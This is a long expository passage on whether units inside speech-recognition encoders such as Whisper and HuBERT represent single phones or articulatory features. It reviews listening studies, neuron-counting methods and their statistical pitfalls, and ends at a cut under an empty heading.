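# Phoneme and articulatory-feature units in speech recognition encoders

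## Phones, articulatory features and the parts of a speech encoder

Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of spoken language into text. Most current systems start with an encoder, a neural network that turns the audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of at least several hundred numbers). A later stage predicts the words from those vectors. Whisper, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM are widely used models with such an encoder.

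Words consist of speech sounds, so researchers have searched the encoder's vectors for units that stand for a single sound, such as the "p" in "pin", or for a class of sounds, such as those made with air flowing through the nose. A unit is anything in the encoder that gives one number at each moment of the recording and that researchers can examine by itself. The open questions are how many units it takes to represent one sound, whether the same units represent sounds in several languages, and whether removing them makes recognition worse. The answers depend partly on how one defines a sound and a unit.

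### Phones and phonemes

A phone is a speech sound as a speaker pronounces it. Linguists write phones in square brackets, as in [p]. A phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a particular language, and linguists write phonemes between slashes, as in /p/. Hayes (2007), in *Introductory Phonology*, gives the English words "time" and "dime" as an example. The two words differ only in their first sound, so /t/ and /d/ are separate phonemes of English.

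One phoneme usually covers several phones. *Chapter 11.6* of an online linguistics text from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, shows this with English /p/. "Pin" begins with an aspirated [pʰ], which is followed by a puff of breath. The "p" in "spin" is a plain [p], without the puff. At the end of "tip", many speakers close their lips without reopening them, which produces an unreleased [p̚]. The position in the word determines which of the three occurs, so no two English words differ only in which one they use, and all three belong to /p/. The grouping depends on the language. In many South Asian languages, aspiration distinguishes words, so [p] and [pʰ] are separate phonemes.

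Hayes estimates that English has roughly 37 to 41 phonemes, depending on the dialect and the analysis, and that languages average about 30. Rotokas, a language of New Guinea, has 11, and !Xóõ, spoken in Botswana and Namibia, has 160. In full phonetic detail, English would have thousands of phones. A study that counts "units per phone" can therefore get quite different results depending on the inventory it uses. If a unit is active for all three kinds of English "p" and for nothing else, it represents the phoneme /p/. If it is active for only [pʰ] of the three, it may be tracking the puff of breath, which also follows the "t" in "top".

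In practice the labels are coarse. TIMIT, a standard corpus with about five hours of English recordings, has detailed sound labels, but researchers usually merge them into 39 classes, as Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did in *wav2vec 2.0*. For larger corpora they use forced alignment, in which a program matches a known transcript to the audio and gives each short stretch a phone label. These programs normally use a pronunciation dictionary that lists the same "p" for "pin" and "spin", so many published results on "phones" are about units closer to English phonemes.

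### Articulatory features

An articulatory feature is a property of how a speaker makes a sound. Voicing is the vibration of the vocal cords, which a speaker can feel with a hand on top of the head during "za" but not during "sa". Place is the point where the lips or tongue narrow or close the mouth. Manner is what happens to the airflow there. A stop blocks it briefly, while a fricative such as [s] lets it hiss through a narrow gap. Nasality depends on the velum, a soft flap at the back of the roof of the mouth that lets air into the nose when it drops.

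| Phone | Voicing | Nasality | Place | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | voiceless | oral | bilabial (both lips) | stop |
| [b] | voiced | oral | bilabial | stop |
| [m] | voiced | nasal | bilabial | nasal |
| [t] | voiceless | oral | alveolar (ridge behind the upper teeth) | stop |
| [d] | voiced | oral | alveolar | stop |
| [n] | voiced | nasal | alveolar | nasal |
| [k] | voiceless | oral | velar (soft palate) | stop |
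| [g] | voiced | oral | velar | stop |

Each phone in the table has a unique combination of values, but each value applies to several phones. For example, five of the eight phones are voiced and three are bilabial. The nasality and manner columns both separate the same nasal consonants from the rest, but vowels can also be nasal, as in French "main" ("hand"). A unit for nasality in general should respond to that vowel, unlike a unit for nasal consonants.

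An encoder could represent these phones with eight units, one for each, or with five: voiced, nasal, bilabial, alveolar and velar. With five units, [p] would be bilabial alone, [b] bilabial and voiced, and [m] bilabial, voiced and nasal. The five units also cover a ninth phone without needing another unit, the [ŋ] at the end of "sing", which is velar, voiced and nasal. Articulatory features therefore matter for comparing languages, because a phone that is new to an encoder may still be a combination of familiar values. Databases such as PanPhon extend the same kind of table to thousands of phones.

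Hayes points out that English speakers often voice [b], [d] and [g] for only part of their duration, or not at all. A unit that tracks vocal cord vibration would therefore not match the label "voiced" on many English frames, and would look like a poor voicing unit even though it measured voicing accurately.

### The four encoders

All four models share the same general design. A few convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the audio, reduce it to one vector every 20 milliseconds. A stack of Transformer blocks then updates those vectors. Each 20-millisecond step is called a frame, and a phone usually lasts several frames.

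In wav2vec 2.0, Baevski and colleagues fed the raw waveform through seven convolutional layers, which output one vector, or frame, every 20 milliseconds (320 samples at 16,000 samples per second). Each frame covers 25 milliseconds of sound. The smaller model, BASE, has 12 Transformer blocks, and the larger one has 24. In the first stage of training, which used no transcripts, the researchers hid about half of the frames. For each hidden frame, the network had to pick the coded version of its true content from a set that also included 100 wrong candidates from the same recording. The researchers then added an output layer and fine-tuned the model on transcribed speech to make a speech recogniser.

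In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) kept this architecture but replaced the line-up with a classification task. They first sorted the frames into 100 clusters by simple acoustic measurements and trained the network to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame. They then sorted the vectors from the trained network's sixth block into 500 clusters and trained again on the new cluster numbers. The clusters have no linguistic labels, but even simple clusters correspond to some degree to speech sounds.

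Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed WavLM as a variation on HuBERT. They mixed noise or a second speaker into part of some training recordings, always less than half of each, and still trained the network to predict the clusters of the original clean speech. They also changed how the Transformer accounts for the distance between frames, and increased the training audio from 60,000 to 94,000 hours.

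Whisper is the only one of these encoders that learned from transcripts from the start. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained the encoder together with a decoder, a second network that writes out the text, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that the supervision is called "weak" because the transcripts are not guaranteed to be accurate, and that the amount of data makes up for this. Whisper's input is a spectrogram, which gives the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. A convolutional layer halves that rate to the usual one frame every 20 milliseconds. The encoder has between 4 and 32 blocks, depending on the model's size.

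None of the four models received phone labels or articulatory features in this training. Whisper received audio with written transcripts, and English spelling is an unreliable guide to sound. The others received only audio. If their encoders contain units for phones, those units arose because they helped to predict hidden audio or written text. Fine-tuning on transcripts can change the vectors, so a study's results may also depend on whether it examines wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM before or after fine-tuning.

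### One frame inside a Transformer block

In wav2vec 2.0 BASE, a frame from the middle of the [m] in "met" enters a block as a vector x of 768 numbers.

1. The attention step compares the frame with all the others in the recording and adds a weighted mix of information from them to x. The vector for 20 milliseconds of [m] can therefore also carry information about the following vowel, or about the whole word.
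2. The feed-forward network multiplies x by a matrix to get 3,072 weighted sums. Each sum passes through a fixed curve called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones close to zero.
3. A second matrix turns the 3,072 results back into 768 numbers. The block adds these to x and passes the sum on to the next block.

Without the normalisation steps, the feed-forward part is:

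h = GELU(W₁x + b₁)
x′ = x + W₂h + b₂

The four types of unit lie in different places in this calculation.

| Unit | Where it lies | How many in BASE |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one entry of h | 3,072 per block |
| Dimension | one entry of the vector that passes between blocks | 768 |
| Direction | a weighted combination of many dimensions | no limit |
| Latent | one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder | the researcher decides |

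A frame's position along a direction is a weighted sum of its 768 numbers. A single dimension is a direction with one weight of 1 and all the others 0.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train on a finished encoder to rebuild the encoder's vectors from a few active entries, or latents, of a large learned dictionary. Papers often call latents "features", which can be confused with articulatory features. Each latent has its own direction and an activation that is zero on most frames. Neurons and dimensions are part of the encoder, but latents also depend on the SAE, so a second SAE for the same encoder may have a somewhat different dictionary.

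### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, such as [s] and a slamming door. Whether two things count as unrelated depends on the list of categories the researcher starts from. A neuron that is active for [m], [n] and [ŋ] seems to respond to a mixture if the list contains phones, but to a single feature, nasality, if it contains articulatory features.

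One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a two-dimensional vector might represent three properties, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, at strength 1, the reading along A's direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. If the network discards negative readings, it recovers A exactly. But when A and B are both present at strength 1, their readings each fall to 0.5. Three properties therefore fit into two dimensions as long as they seldom occur together. Each dimension varies with more than one property, so a researcher who looked only at single dimensions would find them polysemantic.

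Speech encoders may not need this for phones, since forty phones and a dozen or so articulatory features would fit easily into 768 dimensions. Any need would have to come from everything else in the vector, such as the speaker's identity and tone of voice, which Chen and colleagues list alongside the words as information that speech carries. In that case, phones would be good candidates for sharing, because a frame seldom contains two of them. Overlap between the directions for voicing and nasality would do more damage, because the two occur together in every [m]. This is only an inference from the fan example, and a trained encoder may be organised differently.

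### Four claims about units and phones

Papers on this subject often move between four claims that need different evidence:

- **Selectivity.** A unit is more active during [p] than during other phones.
- **Decodability.** A probe, meaning a classifier that researchers train on the encoder's vectors, can tell which frames contain [p].
- **Sufficiency of a few units.** The probe still works when it gets only a handful of units.
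- **Necessity.** Recognition gets worse after ablation, that is, when researchers switch those units off or remove them.

A phone can be decoded from an encoder even if no single unit is selective for it. Suppose each of the 768 dimensions is higher during [p] by a tenth of its standard deviation, and the dimensions vary independently. With equal numbers of [p] frames and other frames, a classifier that used one dimension would be right 52% of the time. Over all 768 dimensions, the small differences add up to 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8 standard deviations, so a classifier that used them all would be right about 92% of the time.

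A probe may also succeed even if the encoder's training contributed little, because the audio already contains information about the phones. Hsu and colleagues got clusters that partly matched phones from basic acoustic measurements alone. Comparing the probe with one on the raw input or on an untrained network helps show what training added.

When several units carry the same information, one can be sufficient without being necessary. If ten neurons carry the same information about [p], a probe needs only one of them, but removing that one may do no harm because nine remain. Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance to [p], because some units affect the scale of the whole vector, and removing one of those could ruin recognition of every phone. Evidence that recognition of [p] needs a unit should therefore show that removing it causes more new errors on [p] than on other phones, and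 more than removing randomly chosen units does.

### Word error rate and phone error rate

The usual measure of damage is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "Pat met the ten men" and the system writes "bat met ten men", the system has made one substitution ("bat" for "Pat"), one deletion ("the") and no insertions, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 40%.

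The phone error rate applies the same formula to phones. The correct sequence is [p æ t m ɛ t ð ə t ɛ n m ɛ n], with 14 phones. The output has [b] in place of [p] and lacks [ð] and [ə], so the rate is (1 + 2 + 0) / 14, or about 21%. Confusing [p] with [b], an error in voicing alone, adds 20 percentage points to this sentence's word error rate but only 7 to its phone error rate.

Word error rate can also hide a loss of phonetic information, because the later stages of a recogniser use context. Whisper's decoder predicts each piece of text from the audio and the text so far, so it might well write "Pat" even if the encoder's vectors no longer separated [p] from [b]. Results from Baevski and colleagues give an idea of how much a language model can contribute. They fine-tuned BASE on ten minutes of transcribed speech and tested it on clean audiobook recordings. With the same encoder, the word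 error rate was 9.1% using a simple language model based on four-word sequences and 6.9% using a Transformer language model.

Comparisons of word error rate between papers also need care, because the metric penalises differences in spelling and formatting that no listener would count as mistakes. When Radford and colleagues standardised the text before scoring, the rate on several datasets fell by up to half. Comparing error rates before and after ablation within a single study, with the same text processing, avoids most of this problem.

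### Earlier evidence from brains and acoustic networks

Evidence for selectivity is older than these encoders. Mesgarani, Cheung and colleagues (2014), in *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus*, recorded from the surface of the brain in six epilepsy patients who listened to 500 English sentences. For each electrode and each of 33 phonemes, they counted how many of the other phonemes produced a clearly different response. Most electrodes were selective for a group of phonemes, such as stops or nasals, rather than a single phoneme, and manner divided the electrodes more strongly than place did. Each surface electrode pools the activity of many nerve cells, so this group selectivity could have been an average over more specialised cells. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* reports recordings from 685 individual cells in the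 same region. Many of these also encoded properties of consonants and vowels, while others followed pitch or loudness. Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, examined a network they had trained to recognise phonemes. Nodes selective for particular manners and places appeared in the first hidden layer, and the selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. Nodes with similar selectivity reacted to different examples of the same class, which suggests that the network uses several nodes to represent even one articulatory feature. Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2016), in *On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models*, found that the deeper layers mostly served to separate phones that sound alike. Their network was trained to predict phoneme labels, however, so some selectivity for speech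 sounds was to be expected. It would be more surprising in wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper, which never received such labels.

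## Listening to the sounds that activate a neuron

One way to look for phone units in Whisper is to find the recordings that activate a neuron most strongly and listen to them. Researchers call such recordings maximally activating examples. The method needs no phone labels:

1. Run thousands of short clips through the encoder and store the neuron's activation at every frame.
2. Rank the clips by their highest activation and keep the top few.
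3. In each of these, turn up the volume around the frame where the activation peaks.
4. Play the clips and write down what they have in common at that point.

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), Ellena Reid applied this method to Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million parameters and four encoder blocks. Reid used 10,000 two-second clips, or about a million frames.

Turning up the volume at the peak only helps if a frame's vector still mainly represents the sound at that moment, and attention could have mixed in a lot of information from other frames. Reid tested this on one recording by replacing parts of the encoder's final output with its output for empty padding. Replacing the first second removed the first two words from the transcript and kept the rest. Replacing half a second in the middle removed the two words spoken there. Although this was only one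 recording, it suggests that information about a word stays close to where the word occurs.

### Reid's table of 50 neurons

Reid listened to the sounds that activate neurons 0 to 49 in the feed-forward network of block 2 (the third block, counting from 0). The table covers about 3% of the layer's 1,536 neurons. Reid gave no totals, but the table lists 37 neurons with a speech-sound label, 10 with no label, and 3 labelled as noise or the sound of a microphone turning on.

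| Kind of label | Neurons | Examples, with neuron numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One consonant | 17 | "m" (0), "p" (19, 33), "w" (7, 47, 49) |
| One vowel | 5 | "a" (36), "i" (5, 39) |
| Several alternatives | 8 | "j/ch/sh" (1), "c/q" (3), "b/d" (24), "A/E/I" (37) |
| Sequence or short word | 6 | "the" (9), "st" (15), "air" (42) |
| Capital "I" or small "l" | 1 | 16 |
| Noise or microphone | 3 | 6, 12, 38 |
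| No label | 10 | 11, 17, 25 |

Several neurons share a label, which is relevant to how many units it takes to represent a phone. Three of the first 50 neurons are labelled "w". The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so these 50 are effectively a random sample, and the whole layer might contain about 90 neurons for "w". With only three cases, though, the true number could also be 20 or 200. The three may also respond in different contexts, with one active mainly at the start of words and another mainly after "q". None of the 50 labels stands for [f], [v] or [h].

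The results differ between blocks. Reid's examples from the last block include a neuron for "f", but also one for "said" and one for "way" or "wait", so some neurons there may represent longer stretches of speech. In comments on the study's post on the online forum LessWrong, Reid, under the user name EllenaR (2023), reported that no neurons in the first two blocks were "listenable". Reid guessed that they are active for frequency patterns that people do not recognise as sounds.

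### Weaker activations of neurons 1 and 3

Some neurons seemed to detect a single phoneme in the clips that activated them most strongly. Reid then played clips that activated them less strongly and found that neuron 1 was active for "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 for "c" and "g". Reid concluded that both are polysemantic.

Whether they are depends on whether these sounds count as unrelated. Reid used ordinary letters, so the phones in this table are an interpretation:

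| Neuron | Letters | Phone | Voicing | Place | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sh | [ʃ] | voiceless | postalveolar | fricative |
| 1 | ch | [tʃ] | voiceless | postalveolar | affricate |
| 1 | j | [dʒ] | voiced | postalveolar | affricate |
| 3 | c | [k] | voiceless | velar | stop |
| 3 | g | [g] | voiced | velar | stop |

All three sounds for neuron 1 are postalveolar, which means that the vocal tract is narrowest just behind the ridge the tongue touches for [t] and [d]. The sounds for neuron 3 are all velar if "c" stands for [k], as in "cat", and "g" for [g], as in "get". English "c" can also be [s], as in "city", but Reid's table labels neuron 3 "c/q", and "q" is almost always [k]. The two neurons could therefore each be a unit for an articulatory class, one postalveolar and one velar.

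To separate the two readings, one would need speech with a phone label on every frame, and would measure how often each neuron is active during each phone. A postalveolar unit should also be active for [ʒ], the other English postalveolar fricative, as in "measure", and a velar unit should also be active for [ŋ], the other English velar consonant, as in "sing". If neuron 3 were active for [k] and [g] but not for [ŋ], it would be a unit for velar stops, a narrower articulatory class. A polysemantic neuron would be inactive for some phones in the class, or active for phones with no obvious connection to it, such as [m]. The measure has to be a rate for each phone because [ʒ] is so rare in English that it would hardly ever appear among a neuron's top clips, even if the neuron were active every time it occurred.

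It would also help to know how each phone's activations are spread over the neuron's range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured this for topics in language models, using labelled texts. In the single dimensions (which they call neurons) most strongly associated with a topic, each topic's activations formed a separate bell curve with limited overlap. If [ʃ], [tʃ] and [dʒ] had separate ranges, neuron 1's activation would also help to tell them apart, and the neuron would represent more than place. If the three ranges coincided, it would represent only what the sounds share.

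Not every entry in the table fits an articulatory class. Neuron 24 is labeled "b/d", which looks like the voiced stops without [g]. It may also respond to [g], more weakly, but Reid published the test of weaker activation ranges only for neurons 1 and 3.

### The Mozilla Builders replication

Konstantine Sadov replicated Reid's work in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, written in November 2024 and published by Mozilla Builders, a programme for software developers. Sadov examined the same layer of Whisper tiny with LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook recordings, and found that the clips that activated each neuron most strongly matched Reid's table. Sadov also put the neurons online so that others could check them. The notes published with the code in *FREUD*, under the user name ksadov, include one possible disagreement. Reid had labelled neuron 38 as a microphone turning on, but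 it seemed to be most active at the start of an exclamation. Sadov also looked beyond the first 50 neurons and found that neuron 1110 is active before pauses where a comma would appear in the transcript.

At weaker activations of neuron 1, Sadov heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr". These all sound somewhat like "j", and Sadov suggested that the neuron may represent only "j", with lower activation meaning less certainty. This is a third reading, besides polysemanticity and an articulatory class. "Tr" and "dr" would also fit a postalveolar unit, since many English speakers begin "train" almost like "chain", but "s" would not, because [s] is alveolar. Since [s] shares a strong hiss with the others, neuron 1 may follow the acoustics more closely than the place of articulation. Measured rates for each phone would help here too. If Sadov is right, activation should fall gradually as sounds become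 less like [dʒ], with no jump at the edge of the postalveolar class.

Sadov doubted the neurons mostly because of their negative activations. Some of neuron 0's most negative values occurred on "m", but a neuron that measured the presence of "m" should be most negative where there is clearly no "m". Neuron 1 often dipped to between −0.17 and −0.15 just before and just after a strong positive peak. Sadov took this "bookending" as evidence that the neurons do not encode sounds in a simple linear way.

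The shape of GELU, the curve that produces a neuron's activation, offers a more ordinary explanation. Its lowest possible output is about −0.17, which it reaches when the neuron's weighted sum is about −0.75. For sums further below zero, the output goes back up towards zero. Suppose the sum for neuron 1 is −3 during most sounds and rises to 3 during [dʒ]. It has to pass −0.75 on the way up and again on the way down:

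| Weighted sum | −3 | −0.75 | 3 | −0.75 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.00 | −0.17 | 3.00 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

The dips would then occur at the edges of the sound. The most negative activations of neuron 0 could likewise come from the beginnings and ends of "m", or from weak examples of it. Sadov also found isolated negative activations of neuron 1 on "s", which might be partial matches that raised the sum only to −0.75. This is an inference from the formula, and anyone with the model could check it by looking at the sums before GELU.

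### Neurons compared with single dimensions

Sadov also tried the method on single dimensions of the vector that block 2 passes on. None corresponded to a recognisable sound. The clearest patterns were in one dimension that went up and down about every 0.7 seconds and another that had regularly spaced peaks in the silence before speech.

Sadov had reason to expect this difference. Apart from the normalisation steps, the blocks use the vector x only through matrices such as W₁. If one rotated x, so that every new dimension was a mixture of old ones, and built the opposite rotation into those matrices, W₁x would stay the same and the model would produce the same transcripts. The design therefore doesn't favour giving [m] its own dimension in x. But GELU acts on each entry of h separately, so rotating h would change the result. This makes training more likely to line up sounds with single neurons,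 though that isn't guaranteed. Reid and Sadov both later trained sparse autoencoders on the block's output and found latents that are each activated by what sounds like a single phone.

The contrast also makes it less likely that a listener trying to hear a phone would have heard one regardless of the sounds, though Sadov does not report how many dimensions the comparison included.

### Weaknesses of listening

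The labels are English spellings, so "th" may be the voiceless [θ] of "thin" or the voiced [ð] of "this", and "a" could be any of several vowels. Neuron 16 is labelled with a capital "I" in Reid's blog post and a small "l" in the EllenaR version, so it is unclear whether the neuron responds to a vowel or a consonant. The labels also don't indicate whether the neuron for "m" is active for [m] in other languages.

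Apparently one person assigned each label, and that person knew which clips came from which neuron. Sadov's replication is a partial check, but Sadov had Reid's table at hand while listening. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows why a blind comparison matters. The researchers collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units in BERT, a language model from Google, did the same for 33 random directions, and drew 29 sets of sentences at random. Two annotators, who did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones, looked for a pattern in each. Both found one for 80% of the units, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The top sentences did have something in common, but the units were no more meaningful than the random directions. The patterns also changed with the dataset. One unit seemed to represent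 questions about song titles in one dataset and sentences beginning with a date in another, and units averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Their units were dimensions in the sense used here, so random directions were bound to be a strong baseline. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for Whisper, in which several trained phoneticians would transcribe a mix of clips that activate neurons, clips that activate random directions and clips of random moments of speech, without knowing which was which.

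Top clips also show very little of a neuron's behaviour. If 3% of Reid's million frames belong to [m], a neuron active for all 30,000 of them could produce the same ten clips as one active for only 300. In image-recognition networks, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports that labels fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but that images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colour still fit better than labels for complex ones. Phones may be closer to colours in this respect, but neurons 1 and 3 looked different when Reid tested weaker activation ranges.

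Reid also notes that a neuron's top clips are limited to sounds in the dataset. The alternative is to compute an ideal input from scratch, adjusting it until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) did this for an older type of speech recogniser. For the five neurons most responsive to the vowel in "cat", the ideal input had most of its energy around 700 and 1,900 hertz, close to the vowel's two main resonances. For the "t" neurons, it was a series of abrupt changes across most frequencies. These results are plausible, but they are pictures of a spectrum and harder to judge by ear than recorded speech.

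Neither Reid nor Sadov tested whether Whisper depends on these neurons, since neither switched any off to see which words it would then transcribe incorrectly.

### Larger encoders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Reid's exercise on the neurons of a larger speech encoder. One obstacle is the number of neurons. According to *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the encoder of Whisper-large-v3 has 163,840 feed-forward neurons, enough to fill more than 3,000 tables the size of Reid's. Huang and colleagues scored each neuron by how much higher its peak activation was on a real clip than on random noise, rather than by listening to the sounds that activated it. Amplifying the highest-scoring neurons helped audio question-answering models judge properties such as a speaker's age and emotion, and raised one model's average accuracy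 from 13.1% to 38.8%. A neuron for [m] would also score highly, because the noise contains no [m], so the amplified neurons may include phone units, but this can't be checked without phone labels.

This listening can be partly automated. In *AND*, Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) had one model describe each clip in words and another summarise what a neuron's top clips had in common. They then removed anything that was also true of the clips with the lowest activations, a useful control that Reid's study lacks. However, their networks recognised environmental sounds, and current captioning models are poor at phonetic detail. When Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) automatically captioned latents from a speech encoder in *AudioSAE*, a latent for the syllable "ba" was described as "a man is speaking".

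In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) had human experts check automatic labels for units in the language-model part of Qwen2-Audio, a seven-billion-parameter system. The experts listened to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated the labels from 0 to 5. Labels averaged 2.13 for the model's original dimensions and 4.29 for SAE latents, which fits Sadov's experience that single dimensions are hard to interpret. But Faisal and colleagues kept only the units whose top clips resembled each other as whole recordings. That would exclude most phone units, because two recordings that both contain a clear [p] may have nothing else in common.

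## Counting which neurons are active during each phone

Forced alignment supplies the phone labels needed to test Reid's neuron 1. With a label on every frame, a program can count how often each neuron is active during [ʃ], [s] or [m] across hours of speech.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, counted which neurons are active during each phone in MelHuBERT, a simplified HuBERT that takes a spectrogram as input instead of the raw waveform. *MelHuBERT*, the paper that introduced the model, reports that it compares well with HuBERT on phone recognition and took 31.2% less time to pre-train. The model was trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and Lin and colleagues did most of their counting on a small development set from the same corpus. Like Reid, they looked at neurons in the feed-forward network, of which MelHuBERT has 3,072 in each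 layer.

### From labelled frames to activation patterns

GELU hardly ever outputs exactly zero, so there is no obvious point at which a neuron switches on. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons against each other:

1. On each frame, take the absolute value of every neuron's activation.
2. Count the top 1% of the layer, about 31 of the 3,072 neurons, as active on that frame.
3. For each phone, work out the percentage of its frames on which each neuron is active.
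4. Put a neuron in the phone's set if that percentage is above 1%.

As a formula, the set for phone k is:

S_k = { j : p(neuron j is active | the frame's label is k) > 1% }

The 1% in the last step is the chance level. Since about 31 of 3,072 neurons are active on any frame, the average neuron is active on 1% of the frames of any phone. Taking absolute values probably makes little difference, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. A negative activation can only reach the top 31 if almost every other neuron is close to zero, so dips like those Sadov noticed around the peaks of neuron 1 would rarely count as active.

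A phone's activation pattern is its set written as ones and zeros, with one entry for each neuron that is in at least one phone's set. Here are invented rates for six neurons and three phones:

| Neuron | [m] | [n] | [s] | What the neuron follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 0.2% | nasality |
| 2 | 12% | 0.6% | 0.1% | [m] |
| 3 | 0.5% | 9% | 8% | alveolar place |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 22% | [s] |
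| 5 | 3% | 3% | 3% | speech in general |
| 6 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | none of these |

Neuron 6 is in no set, so the patterns have five entries. They are 11001 for [m], 10101 for [n] and 00111 for [s]. The patterns for [m] and [s] differ in four entries. The pattern for [n] differs from each in two, because [n] shares nasality with [m] and place with [s].

### Group neurons and property neurons

Lin and colleagues sorted 39 English phones into 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 voiceless consonants. As usual with forced alignment, these are closer to phonemes than to phones in the strict sense. For each class i, the researchers collected the neurons that were in the sets of at least 80% of its phones. They called this collection N_i and then removed every neuron that also qualified for another class:

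G_i = N_i \ (the union of N_j over all other classes j)

P = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ G_n

The neurons in G_i are the group neurons of class i. Together, the group neurons of all classes form P, the property neurons for phones. The 80% rule means 12 of the 15 vowels, 12 of the 15 voiced consonants and 8 of the 9 voiceless ones.

In the invented example, let [m] and [n] be the voiced class and [s] the voiceless class. Neurons 1 and 5 qualify for the voiced class, and neurons 3, 4 and 5 for the voiceless class. The method drops neuron 5 because it qualifies for both, which leaves neuron 1 in the voiced group and neurons 3 and 4 in the voiceless group. Neuron 3 is mislabeled as voiceless because it is active for alveolar sounds, which include all of the voiceless class, [s], but only half of the voiced class, [n].

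Lin and colleagues also applied the same formulas with each phone as its own class. The 80% rule then has no effect, and a neuron belongs to [p] if it is in the set for [p] and in no other phone's set.

### How the phones cluster

Lin and colleagues compared the patterns using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a map. The model was given no labels for categories such as nasals or vowels, but in layer 8 the nasals formed one cluster and the diphthongs (gliding vowels such as the one in "time") formed another. The semi-vowels (in their grouping, the first sounds of "red", "yes", "wet" and "let") lay between the vowels and the other consonants.

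The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how tightly the three classes clustered. For one phone, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the rest of its own class and b is the average distance to the nearest other class. A score of 1 means very tight clusters, and 0 means the phone is as close to another class as to its own. If distance is the number of differing entries, [m] in the invented example scores (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5 and [n] scores 0. In MelHuBERT, phones clustered well in every layer and best in layer 8. The patterns for gender and pitch clustered tightly only in the first two layers and the last.

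Some of this clustering could come from the audio itself, since [m] and [n] sound alike. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017) describes a similar analysis of an older network. In every layer, the distances between phonemes' activation vectors correlated with the distances between the phonemes in the speech signal, most strongly in the lower layers. An untrained network would also tend to give similar sounds similar top-31 lists. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) points out that earlier studies of phonology in speech networks had not tested phoneme classification on randomly initialised versions of their models. Lin and colleagues do not report results for an untrained network either, so it is unclear how much of the clustering in MelHuBERT came from training. The peak at layer 8 suggests that training contributed something, because similarity in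 the input alone would more likely produce a peak in the first layers.

### HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM

Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, and compared each model's best layer. They found phone clusters in all three, but wav2vec 2.0 differed from the others in having particularly low scores for gender and pitch.

Models with similar scores can still use their individual neurons differently. El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury (2024), in *Speech Representation Analysis Based On Inter- And Intra-model Similarities*, compared wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT without using labels. They found that the two models had similar subspaces, or sets of directions, but not similar concepts in individual neurons. A neuron for nasals in HuBERT may therefore have no single counterpart in wav2vec 2.0, even if both models represent nasality.

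Fine-tuning MelHuBERT to recognise phones, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, did not noticeably improve its score for phones. Fine-tuning it to identify speakers made the gender and pitch clusters much tighter. Lin and colleagues conclude that the phone patterns stay much the same when a model learns to recognise phones. The score doesn't fully support this, because it depends on the distances between patterns, which would not change even if all the neurons had swapped roles. A direct test would compare the set of neurons active during each phone before and after fine-tuning.

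### How many neurons

When Lin and colleagues shrank the model to its property neurons for phones, gender and pitch, they removed about 80% of all neurons. This left an average of roughly 600 per layer across the three properties, with some neurons belonging to more than one. Early layers had far more property neurons than the last layer. The researchers suggest that the information is harder to access in early layers, so identifying a property takes more neurons.

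The counting method could produce the same difference. Each frame has about 31 active neurons, so the neurons' activation rates for [m] always sum to about 31. Suppose that in one layer the same 31 neurons are active on every [m] frame, while in another layer 620 neurons are each active on 5% of them. The set for [m] has 31 neurons in the first layer and 620 in the second. The larger set doesn't show that all 620 neurons are needed to identify [m], since a probe might do just as well with 20 of them.

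The same sum limits how many strongly selective neurons there can be. At most 62 neurons in a layer can be active on at least half of a phone's frames, and at most 310 on at least a tenth. At a threshold of 1%, almost the whole layer could qualify. Reporting the size of each phone's set at several thresholds would therefore reveal much more about how many units a phone needs than a total at 1%.

### Clusters in place of phone labels

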